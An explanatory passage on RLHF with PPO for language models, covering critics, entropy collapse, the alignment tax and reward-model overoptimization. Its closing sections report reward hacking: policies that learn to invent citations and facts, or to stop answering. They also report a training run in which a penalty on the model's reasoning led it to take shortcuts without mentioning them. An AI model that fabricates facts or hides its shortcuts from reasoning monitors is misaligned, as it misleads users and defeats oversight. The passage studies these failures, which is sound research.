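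If a summary reaches the length limit without an end-of-sequence token, there is no valid position at which to read the reward model's score. Huang and colleagues give these summaries a fixed score of −1 instead, and they believe the original code did the same. This is meant to teach the policy to finish within the limit, and their trained models did learn to stop.

Because unfinished summaries get a fixed score of −1, the absolute level of the reward model's scores also matters, but human comparisons don't determine that level. Huang and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries average zero. Even then, the −1 discourages unfinished summaries only if finished ones usually score higher. Two sample summaries from their 1-billion-parameter supervised model scored −3.4 and −4.0 on the largest reward model. If such scores are common early in training, a policy could get a higher score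 by leaving its summaries unfinished.

Some programs whiten the rewards, which means they divide the per-token rewards in each minibatch by their standard deviation before computing advantages. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, whitening made summaries shorter, and the judge preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well, so the drop in preference seems to come mostly from length.

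The formula suggests a possible reason. The code subtracts the mean reward $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and adds the mean back:

$$r_t' = \frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu = \frac{r_t}{\sigma} + \mu\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The last term is the same for every token. If $\mu$ is positive and $\sigma$ is below 1, the term is negative, so it penalizes each extra token. For a 30-token summary with a score of 4.5 and negligible KL penalties, $\mu$ is 0.15 and $\sigma$ is about 0.81, so the term subtracts about 0.04 from each token's reward. If $\sigma$ were above 1, the term would be positive and would reward longer summaries.

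### What the early systems achieved

Labelers preferred the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was trained with human feedback, to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger that had only supervised training 43% of the time. Some of the improvement came from length, since the models trained with human feedback wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their preference rates by about 5 percentage points, but labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

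Labelers preferred responses from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions, they preferred InstructGPT's responses 71 ± 4% of the time. InstructGPT's final training stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

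Both results measure the effect of the whole pipeline. InstructGPT was trained with human demonstrations, a reward model and PPO, and GPT-3 with none of them, so the 85% doesn't show how much each contributed. The summarization comparison comes closer to isolating PPO because both models had supervised training, but the difference between them still reflects the human comparisons and the reward model as well as PPO. Neither paper includes a model trained without a critic, so the results don't show whether the critic helped.

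Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-N, a method that has no critic and doesn't train the policy. It samples several summaries and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the reward model and that PPO was one of several ways to use it. PPO's practical advantage is that the trained model needs to write only one summary, whereas best-of-N requires several every time.

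### Regressions and PPO-ptx

Training on human preferences made InstructGPT worse at some other tasks, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they mixed ordinary pretraining into PPO, a variant they call PPO-ptx. Each update also raises the probability of text from GPT-3's original training data:

$$L_{\text{ptx}}(\theta) = L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

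Here $z$ is a passage of pretraining text, and the weight $\kappa$ is 27.8. The name "InstructGPT" refers to the PPO-ptx models, so the 85% result comes from models trained with this term.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt includes worked examples. DROP and SQuADv2 test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. Higher scores are better on every benchmark.

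| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

PPO-ptx recovered most of the lost performance on DROP, all of it on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of it on translation. The model with only supervised training also scored below GPT-3 on three of the four benchmarks, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the regressions. Labelers liked the responses of PPO and PPO-ptx about equally. Zheng and colleagues later found that PPO also lowered the score on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, and that mixing in pretraining data reduced the decline.

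Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference policy. Even a coefficient of 2, a hundred times the usual value, didn't restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and it greatly reduced the reward. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the policy's responses to the training prompts, which include few tasks like these, while pretraining text covers a much wider range.

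InstructGPT's training used eight pretraining examples for every response in the PPO stage, which doubled the training time. The extra data made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run of the two smaller policies diverged at learning rates above about 8 × 10⁻⁶. Even with this data, when Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

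## Does the critic balance exploration against exploitation?

In PPO, the policy explores because software samples its tokens at random, and the critic plays no part in the sampling. The critic can affect exploration indirectly, because its predictions help decide which tokens become more likely, and so what the policy writes later. People often describe the actor-critic structure as a balance between exploration and exploitation, in which the actor tries new things and the critic steers it toward what works, but this is mostly wrong.

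### Where exploration comes from

Exploitation means repeating what has earned high rewards so far, and exploration means trying something else, which may turn out worse or better. A language model exploits when it writes the kind of response it is already likely to produce, and explores when it writes less likely ones, such as an unusual method for a math problem.

PPO learns only from responses that the policy generates. If a method has a 1% chance of appearing in each response to a prompt, a batch with 16 responses to that prompt will include it about 15% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, the batch will include it about 0.16% of the time.

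Developers can adjust this variety with the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before software turns them into probabilities. Suppose a token has a probability of 10% at a temperature of 1, and the only alternative has 90%. The rarer token's probability rises to 19% at a temperature of 1.5 and falls to 2.5% at 0.6. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled at a temperature of 1 in training, where the model needs variety to learn from. In testing, where the aim is to get the model's best answer, they used 0.6 on three of seven mathematics benchmarks and always took the most likely token on the other four.

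None of these calculations uses the critic. Swapping in a different critic would leave the current batch of responses exactly as it was.

The critic affects the tradeoff between bias and variance, which λ controls. This tradeoff differs from the one between exploration and exploitation because it concerns how accurately PPO judges responses the policy has already written. Wei and colleagues compare methods by how closely the direction of their gradient estimates matches the true policy gradient. They note that this measure can't rank methods that depart from the gradient on purpose, such as those that add an entropy bonus. Even a perfect estimate of the gradient of expected reward gives the policy no extra credit for trying responses whose value is uncertain.

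### Entropy bonuses and the KL penalty

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.33, and a 99/1 split 0.06.

The 2017 PPO paper presents the value function as a way to reduce variance, and suggests adding a separate, optional entropy bonus to the objective "to ensure sufficient exploration". Schulman and colleagues left the bonus out when they compared clipping with KL penalties on simulated robots, but those policies still explored because they drew each movement from a normal distribution around a preferred value.

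The effect of the bonus on a token's raw score $z_a$ follows from the definition:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi(a \mid s)\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) + H(s)\big).$$

This is positive when the token's probability is below $e^{-H}$. In the 90/10 case the threshold is 0.72, so the bonus raises the rarer token and lowers the common one, whether the rarer token starts a clever argument or is a typo. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *CDE*. The entropy at a given point is the same whichever token the policy then samples, so the bonus doesn't penalize a confident mistake.

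Stiennon and colleagues note that the KL penalty also acts as an entropy bonus. Expanding the penalty shows why:

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big].$$

The first term on the right is an entropy bonus with coefficient $\beta$. The second favors text that the reference policy is likely to generate, so the variety it preserves is mostly among sensible responses. But it also discourages good responses that the reference policy would very rarely generate.

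At the usual coefficients, the KL penalty only weakly protects variety. The policy that maximizes the score minus the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a one-point lead in score over another response multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-scoring one by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. A lead of 0.05 points multiplies them by only 2.7. At the optimum, the penalty therefore preserves variety mainly among responses with nearly equal scores.

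Neither entropy bonuses nor penalties for distance from the reference model have worked very well for training on mathematics. Cui and colleagues found that entropy bonuses with coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy steady but didn't beat the other runs on accuracy. A penalty for distance from the reference model also kept entropy steady but made accuracy worse. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also describes fixed entropy coefficients as brittle. It tried switching the bonus on and off to hold entropy near a target, which reduced the loss of entropy but required careful tuning of the target.

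### How a baseline can change what the policy learns

The choice of baseline may affect exploration, even though any baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. The proof of this covers only one update from a fixed policy. In training, each update changes what the policy samples next, so chance differences in early samples can have lasting effects.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Beyond variance reduction*, using problems small enough to analyze fully. In the simplest, a policy chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0. With a baseline of −1, the better option has an advantage of 2 and the worse one an advantage of 1. Both are positive, so whichever option the policy samples becomes more likely. After a few unlucky choices, the policy rarely tries the better option again. It settled on the worse option in 5% of runs at the smallest of three step sizes,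 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. With a baseline between 0 and 1 this can't happen, because sampling the worse option makes it less likely.

Chung and colleagues call the effect of a low baseline "committal", because the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever actions it happened to try. A high baseline makes the policy less likely to repeat its recent actions, which slows learning but preserves more exploration.

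A low baseline might do harm simply by adding noise, so another experiment compared two baselines with exactly the same variance. The policy had three options, worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and it started with less than a 1% chance of choosing the best one. One baseline was 0.5 above the value that minimizes variance, and the other 0.5 below it. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best option, while some runs with the lower baseline and some with the minimum-variance baseline got stuck on the option worth 0.7.

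Runs that used the policy's true value as the baseline also reached the best option. Chung and colleagues explain that this value tends to be higher than the minimum-variance baseline once the policy favors good options. In the earlier example with rewards of 10 and 9, the value was also higher than that baseline once the policy favored the better response.

The pattern also appeared in a task with many steps, where an agent had to cross a grid of four rooms. The nearer rooms had goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest had one worth 1. Policies trained with lower baselines lost entropy faster and tended to get stuck, and with the lowest baseline the agent eventually could not reach any goal in time. Higher baselines led to higher returns, though the policies stayed too random to become optimal.

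*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that the value baseline helps the natural policy gradient mainly by making updates less aggressive. Lower variance can't be the reason it helps, because the paper proves that the variance can grow without limit with or without a baseline.

These results may exaggerate the effect for language models. Chung and colleagues' three-option and grid experiments use the natural policy gradient, as does the 2023 proof. This method makes especially large updates when the policy samples an unlikely option. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient eventually finds the better of two options, although a negative baseline can leave it stuck for a long time. PPO also limits its updates by clipping.

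A critic whose predictions are too low acts like a low baseline and can lead PPO to reinforce poor responses, but common PPO settings reduce this risk. If rewards are 0 or 1, λ is 1 and the predictions stay between 0 and 1, a wrong answer can never have a positive advantage before normalization. Normalizing the advantages also subtracts their average over the batch, which cancels any error that affects every token equally. But if the critic underrates only some prompts, training with a learned reward model could still reinforce almost anything the policy writes for them.

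### Why entropy collapses

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model's next-token probabilities much more concentrated within a few hundred updates, which researchers call entropy collapse. The policy then writes nearly the same response to a prompt every time, so training has few different responses to compare.

Cui and colleagues measured entropy and performance in 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and programming with no entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

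A simple curve fitted the relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy:

$$R = -a\, e^{H} + b.$$

As entropy approaches zero, accuracy approaches a ceiling of $b - a$. When fitted to the first 36 steps of Qwen2.5 runs, the curve predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Cui and colleagues don't consider the relation universal, because other groups saw different entropy patterns with other starting models or with training data the policy didn't generate.

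A critic doesn't prevent the collapse. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports the collapse in early experiments with both PPO and the critic-free GRPO.

Cui and colleagues explain the collapse with a formula for how one update changes entropy. For the natural policy gradient with learning rate $\eta$, and treating each token's raw score as a separate parameter, the change at a given prefix is approximately

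$$\Delta H(s) \approx -\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a \mid s),\, A(s, a)\big).$$

Entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages and rises when unlikely tokens do. In the earlier algebra problem, the correct minus sign had a probability of 80% and an advantage of 0.125, while the wrong plus sign had 20% and −0.5. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is 0.14, so the update lowers entropy. If the policy instead wrote the correct sign only 20% of the time, that sign's advantage would be 0.5, the wrong sign's would be −0.125, and the covariance would be −0.14. Learning the right answer would then raise entropy, at least until the two signs were equally likely.

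*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for a single token. Rewarding a token raises entropy if the token's probability is below $e^{-H}$ and lowers entropy if it is above. The same threshold determines which tokens an entropy bonus favors.

In Cui and colleagues' test of the formula, the covariance stayed positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling, as expected from a pretrained model that is usually right when it is confident. The covariance was higher for easy prompts than for hard ones, and it varied greatly between tokens. At the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 5.654 over the top 0.02%.

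The critic affects entropy through the advantage. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates a token's effect on entropy into its advantage and a factor that depends only on the policy's probabilities. Adding the same number to every advantage at a prefix leaves the covariance unchanged, so a critic used only as a baseline has no direct effect on the average change in entropy. It has only the indirect effects that Chung and colleagues describe. But if λ is below 1, the advantage also bootstraps from the critic's later estimates, and a critic that overestimates the value of familiar wording gives likely tokens too much credit, which makes entropy fall faster than it should.

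Tests of the formula have given mixed results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared the formula's predictions with the actual change between saved checkpoints. The formula got the direction right in 42 of 44 cases and explained 94% of the variation in the size of the change, though the comparison left out failed runs. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations and suggests that the optimizer is the cause, since the derivation assumes plain gradient steps. The difference in time scale may also matter, because changes between checkpoints average out much of the noise in single steps.

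### Letting rare tokens rise faster

*DAPO* attributes part of the collapse to PPO's upper clipping limit, which holds back rare tokens much more than common ones. In *DAPO*'s runs, the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

The remedy, clip-higher, raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and keeps the lower limit at 0.2. A token whose probability rose by the maximum with every batch would now go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. *DAPO* leaves the lower limit alone because widening it would allow the probabilities of rare tokens to fall to zero. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, removing only the lower limit for rare tokens reduced the policy's variety, which supports this choice.

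With clip-higher, entropy stayed higher and responses were more diverse, but accuracy improved only modestly. *DAPO* added its changes to GRPO one at a time, using a 32-billion-parameter model, and tested them on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. Clip-higher raised the score from 36% to 38%, and all the changes together raised it from 30% to 50%. The largest single gain, 8 points, came from discarding prompts that the policy always or never solved. The benefit of each change may depend on the order in which *DAPO* added them.

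Cui and colleagues instead act on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Their Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a random selection of these tokens, about 0.02% of all tokens. Their KL-Cov penalizes changes from the old policy on the highest-covariance tokens, which were 0.2% of all tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.02% for one with 32 billion. Compared with GRPO, KL-Cov raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.0 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger. Clip-higher gained less than 1 point for the smaller model and a little over 1 for the larger, and it improved early but later became unstable.

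However, Cui and colleagues held entropy at different levels and found no consistent relation between the level and the model's performance.

### Giving the critic a role in exploration

An ordinary critic outputs one number for each prefix, with no measure of how uncertain that number is. A prediction of 0.5 could mean that half of many similar responses succeeded, or that the critic was never trained on anything like this prefix, and only the second case is a reason to explore.

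Dai and colleagues add the missing information by giving the critic several output layers, or heads, on top of one shared language model. Each head trains on a different random subset of the data. The heads should agree about familiar prefixes and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so the standard deviation of their predictions can serve as a bonus for exploring:

$$\hat A_t' = \hat A_t + \omega \min\Big(\frac{|\hat A_t|}{\kappa},\; \alpha\, \mathrm{std}_j\, V_j(s_{t+1})\Big).$$

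Here $\hat A_t$ is the usual advantage estimate, computed from the average of the heads. The coefficient $\alpha$ scales the disagreement, $\kappa$ caps the bonus relative to the advantage, and $\omega$ sets the bonus's overall weight.

Suppose $\omega = 1$, $\kappa = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, and four heads predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 after a token. Their standard deviation is 0.22. If the token's advantage is 0.4, the cap limits the bonus to 0.2 and the new advantage is 0.6. If the advantage is −0.4, the same bonus raises it to −0.2. At these settings, PPO still discourages a token with a negative advantage, but less strongly if the token leads to an unfamiliar state.

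Older exploration methods count how often an agent has visited each state and reward rare visits. Dai and colleagues tried a version of this on whole responses, but their way of grouping similar responses put most of them in the same few groups. They prove that disagreement between the critic's heads approximates a count-based bonus in a simplified setting where values are linear in known features. In their experiments, this disagreement shrank during training and was lower on training problems than on new ones, as expected if it measures unfamiliarity.

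A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics and tested on four benchmarks. For two of these, the table also gives the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Method | Average accuracy | AIME 2024, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.5 | 36.0 | 33.7 |
| PPO, 2 heads | 46.6 | 34.8 | 36.1 |
| PPO, 4 heads | 48.5 | 35.5 | 45.5 |
| PPO, 8 heads | 48.1 | 46.4 | 37.1 |
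| PPO, 16 heads | 48.6 | 41.9 | 38.8 |
| GRPO | 48.2 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
| GRPO with perplexity bonus | 50.6 | 48.5 | 42.5 |

With four or more heads, average accuracy rose by about 2 points. The results for 16 attempts are erratic, partly because each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The comparison with ordinary PPO also doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, because averaging several heads may itself make the value estimates more accurate.

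The best result came from a method with no critic. Dai and colleagues' perplexity bonus adds more to a response's reward the less likely the response was under the policy. Unlikely correct responses therefore earn more than likely correct ones, and likely wrong responses earn the least. The bonus worked best when it stayed strong early in training and then stopped abruptly. A constant bonus gave no improvement over plain GRPO. Disagreement between critic heads is a usable exploration signal, but these results don't suggest that exploration needs a critic.

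### New solutions or more reliable old ones?

How much a policy explores also bears on whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions or mainly makes a model more reliable at producing ones it could already find. Cui and colleagues give the second view conditional support, because their fitted curve implies a ceiling on performance if entropy runs out. They attribute this ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself, so keeping entropy up should raise the ceiling. The gains from KL-Cov are consistent with that explanation.

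*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found that only a small share of the tokens in a model's reasoning have high entropy, and that these act as forks where the response can take different directions. Reinforcement learning largely kept the original model's pattern of certain and uncertain tokens, and mainly adjusted the entropy at the forks. Training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy maintained performance. This suggests that the model mostly learns to choose better among directions it could already take.

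Better choices at individual steps can still produce responses that the original model would almost never write. Suppose a solution needs four unusual steps, and the original model takes each with a probability of 10%. It then produces the full solution about once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each probability to 50%, the model produces the solution about once in 16 attempts, even though training added no step that the model couldn't already take.

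Dai and colleagues' results show how large such a change can be. With 16 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the original 4-billion-parameter model solved 8.4% of the problems at least once, and after GRPO it solved 41.9%. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model couldn't solve the other problems, since a solution with a 1% chance per attempt would usually not appear. But PPO and GRPO also learn from a limited number of attempts, so a solution the policy almost never samples can't contribute much to training until it becomes more likely.

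## Does maximising the learned reward make a model better aligned?

Maximizing the learned reward makes a model better aligned, in the sense of doing what people want, as long as the responses that score higher are also better. But every reward model makes mistakes, and with enough training PPO tends to find responses that score highly because of those mistakes.

The critic can't correct this, because it learns to predict the same scores. Suppose a reward model gives answers that cite a study one extra point, whether or not the study exists. The policy invents a citation in 10% of its answers, and those answers score 3 instead of 2. Just before the point where a citation could begin, an accurate critic predicts 2.1. A token that begins an invented citation therefore gets an advantage of 0.9, while any other token there gets −0.1. The critic helps PPO credit the undeserved point to the token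 that earned it, so the policy needs fewer responses to learn the bad habit. The critic's error is low and the average reward is rising, so the training curves don't show the problem.

Methods without a critic exploit reward models too, as most of the recent experiments below show.

### The 2022 experiment

Researchers call this problem reward model overoptimization. Measuring it is expensive because people would have to judge responses throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of those labels. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to maximize a proxy's score, with no KL penalty, and scored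 the same responses with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. A short formula fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient). Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. The gain falls back to zero at $e d^*$, about 2.7 times that distance. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20 and returns to zero when the KL divergence is 148.

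Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so $d$ grew roughly linearly. If the formula held that far, a run that peaked after 1,000 updates would have lost its whole gain by about update 2,700.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

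Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. Optimization then raises quality half as much as it raises the proxy score, but quality still goes up. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

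They also found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It only made the policy settle closer to the initial policy, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the drift, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

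The experiment leaves out mistakes in human labeling, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. In earlier work with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, and even a perfect model of the labelers' choices would have rewarded that. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and advised caution in extrapolating the formula to models that could.

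### What later work confirmed and revised

The formula also fits results from methods other than PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods such as DPO, which train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

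Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one for a simplified model in which the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

$K$ is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. If $K$ is small, more comparisons don't raise the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the data term, increasing it further doesn't raise the limit and risks overoptimization. $K$ should therefore grow slowly, with the logarithm of the amount of data.

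Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. The value of $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40% over this 500-fold range. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better in two of the settings with noisy labels. The tests selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. According to Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than selection for the same improvement, so these results don't directly give a KL limit for PPO.

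Quality does not always fall sharply. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for 600 steps with RLOO, a critic-free method, and a KL penalty. The gold score leveled off instead of collapsing. In one run it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the learned reward kept rising.

The gap can be measured as the share of the gain in learned reward that the gold score doesn't match, with both scores on a common scale. If the learned reward rises by 2 points and the gold score by 1, that share is 50%. In the same run, it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Across the four pairings of policy and reward model, the final share ranged from 41% to 66%.

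### Why the reward model gets less accurate

A reward model learns from responses written by an early version of the policy, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. PPO then moves the policy toward different responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this shift can cause errors even with unlimited comparisons, because no reward model can represent human preferences exactly. Reward model training finds the best approximation for the original responses, but a different approximation would be best for the new ones.

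For instance, suppose people like answers best at 200 words, and the reward model can only learn whether longer is better or worse. If the original model writes answers of 50 to 150 words, "longer is better" ranks every pair correctly, and more data of the same kind will only confirm it. Once the policy writes answers of 300 to 400 words, the same rule ranks every pair wrongly.

The direct solution is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama instead reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that resemble what the policy now writes. With $\pi_1$ for the original model and $\pi_i$ for the current policy, a pair of responses $y_w$ and $y_l$ to a prompt $x$ gets the weight

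$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\, \pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\, \pi_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

This method applies importance sampling, which PPO uses on tokens, to the reward model's training data. It needs no new labels, but it works only if the old data contains relevant examples. If the original model never wrote a 300-word response, reweighting the data can't teach the reward model that 300 words is too long.

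Retraining the reward model after every update would take too much computation, so they retrain it after every 100,000 responses. Each time, they also make the current policy the reference for the KL penalty and reset the critic, because its predictions are based on the old reward model. Retraining more often worked less well. They suspect this is because a newly reset critic gives poor advantage estimates until it has learned to predict the new rewards.

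In summarization with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a gold model preferred the trained model's summaries to the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three stages of the new method, averaged over three runs. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 points. Single runs of the summarization task separate the ingredients:

| Training method | Win rate against reference summaries |
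|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the critic and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with an updated KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Resetting the critic made almost no difference by itself, as one would expect if the problem lies in the reward.

The evidence for the reweighting itself is weaker. Updating the KL reference accounts for most of the improvement, and the remaining 1 to 4 points are hard to distinguish from chance because repeated runs of ordinary PPO had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The weights also differed very little, because Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama raised them to the power 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. A pair that the new policy is a million times more likely to write therefore counts at most about 1.4% more.

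### Two cases from 2026

Wang and colleagues found that a policy can closely follow its reward model's particular mistakes. They trained one reward model from Qwen3 and another from Llama 3.2 on the same pool of comparisons, giving the Qwen model less data so that both agreed with held-out labels about 80% of the time. Neither reliably rewarded correct answers. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and the Llama one gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up.

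After training, they asked each policy ordinary factual questions, and also asked about 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist.

| Policy | Reward model | Invented details about nonexistent things | Factual questions left unanswered | Factual questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before RL | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
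| Llama | Before RL | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Equal accuracy on held-out comparisons was therefore a very poor guide to how policies trained with the two reward models would behave. The policies that made up fewer facts did so largely because they stopped answering. Wang and colleagues emphasize that the gold score did not fall much, but it was measured on general prompts, which rarely test facts. The Llama policy went from 35% correct answers to 2% without a collapse in that score, so the average score can stay steady even when a policy becomes much less accurate.

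Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, another common fault, hardly changed. The reward models scored such answers about the same as others, so training neither favoured nor penalised them.

In one case at Google, the developers' own penalty caused the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

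In a comparable run where the reward was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. A model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and PPO or any other algorithm that maximises the reward can reinforce the second behaviour.

### How much the remedies help

A KL penalty reliably limits the damage from maximising the learned reward, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the gold score ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak with a KL coefficient of 0.001, and at most 0.007 below with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. Their main experiments used 0.005, and the policies still learned to invent facts or avoid questions. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama found that tuning the coefficient improved PPO's gold score, but their full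 method scored higher.

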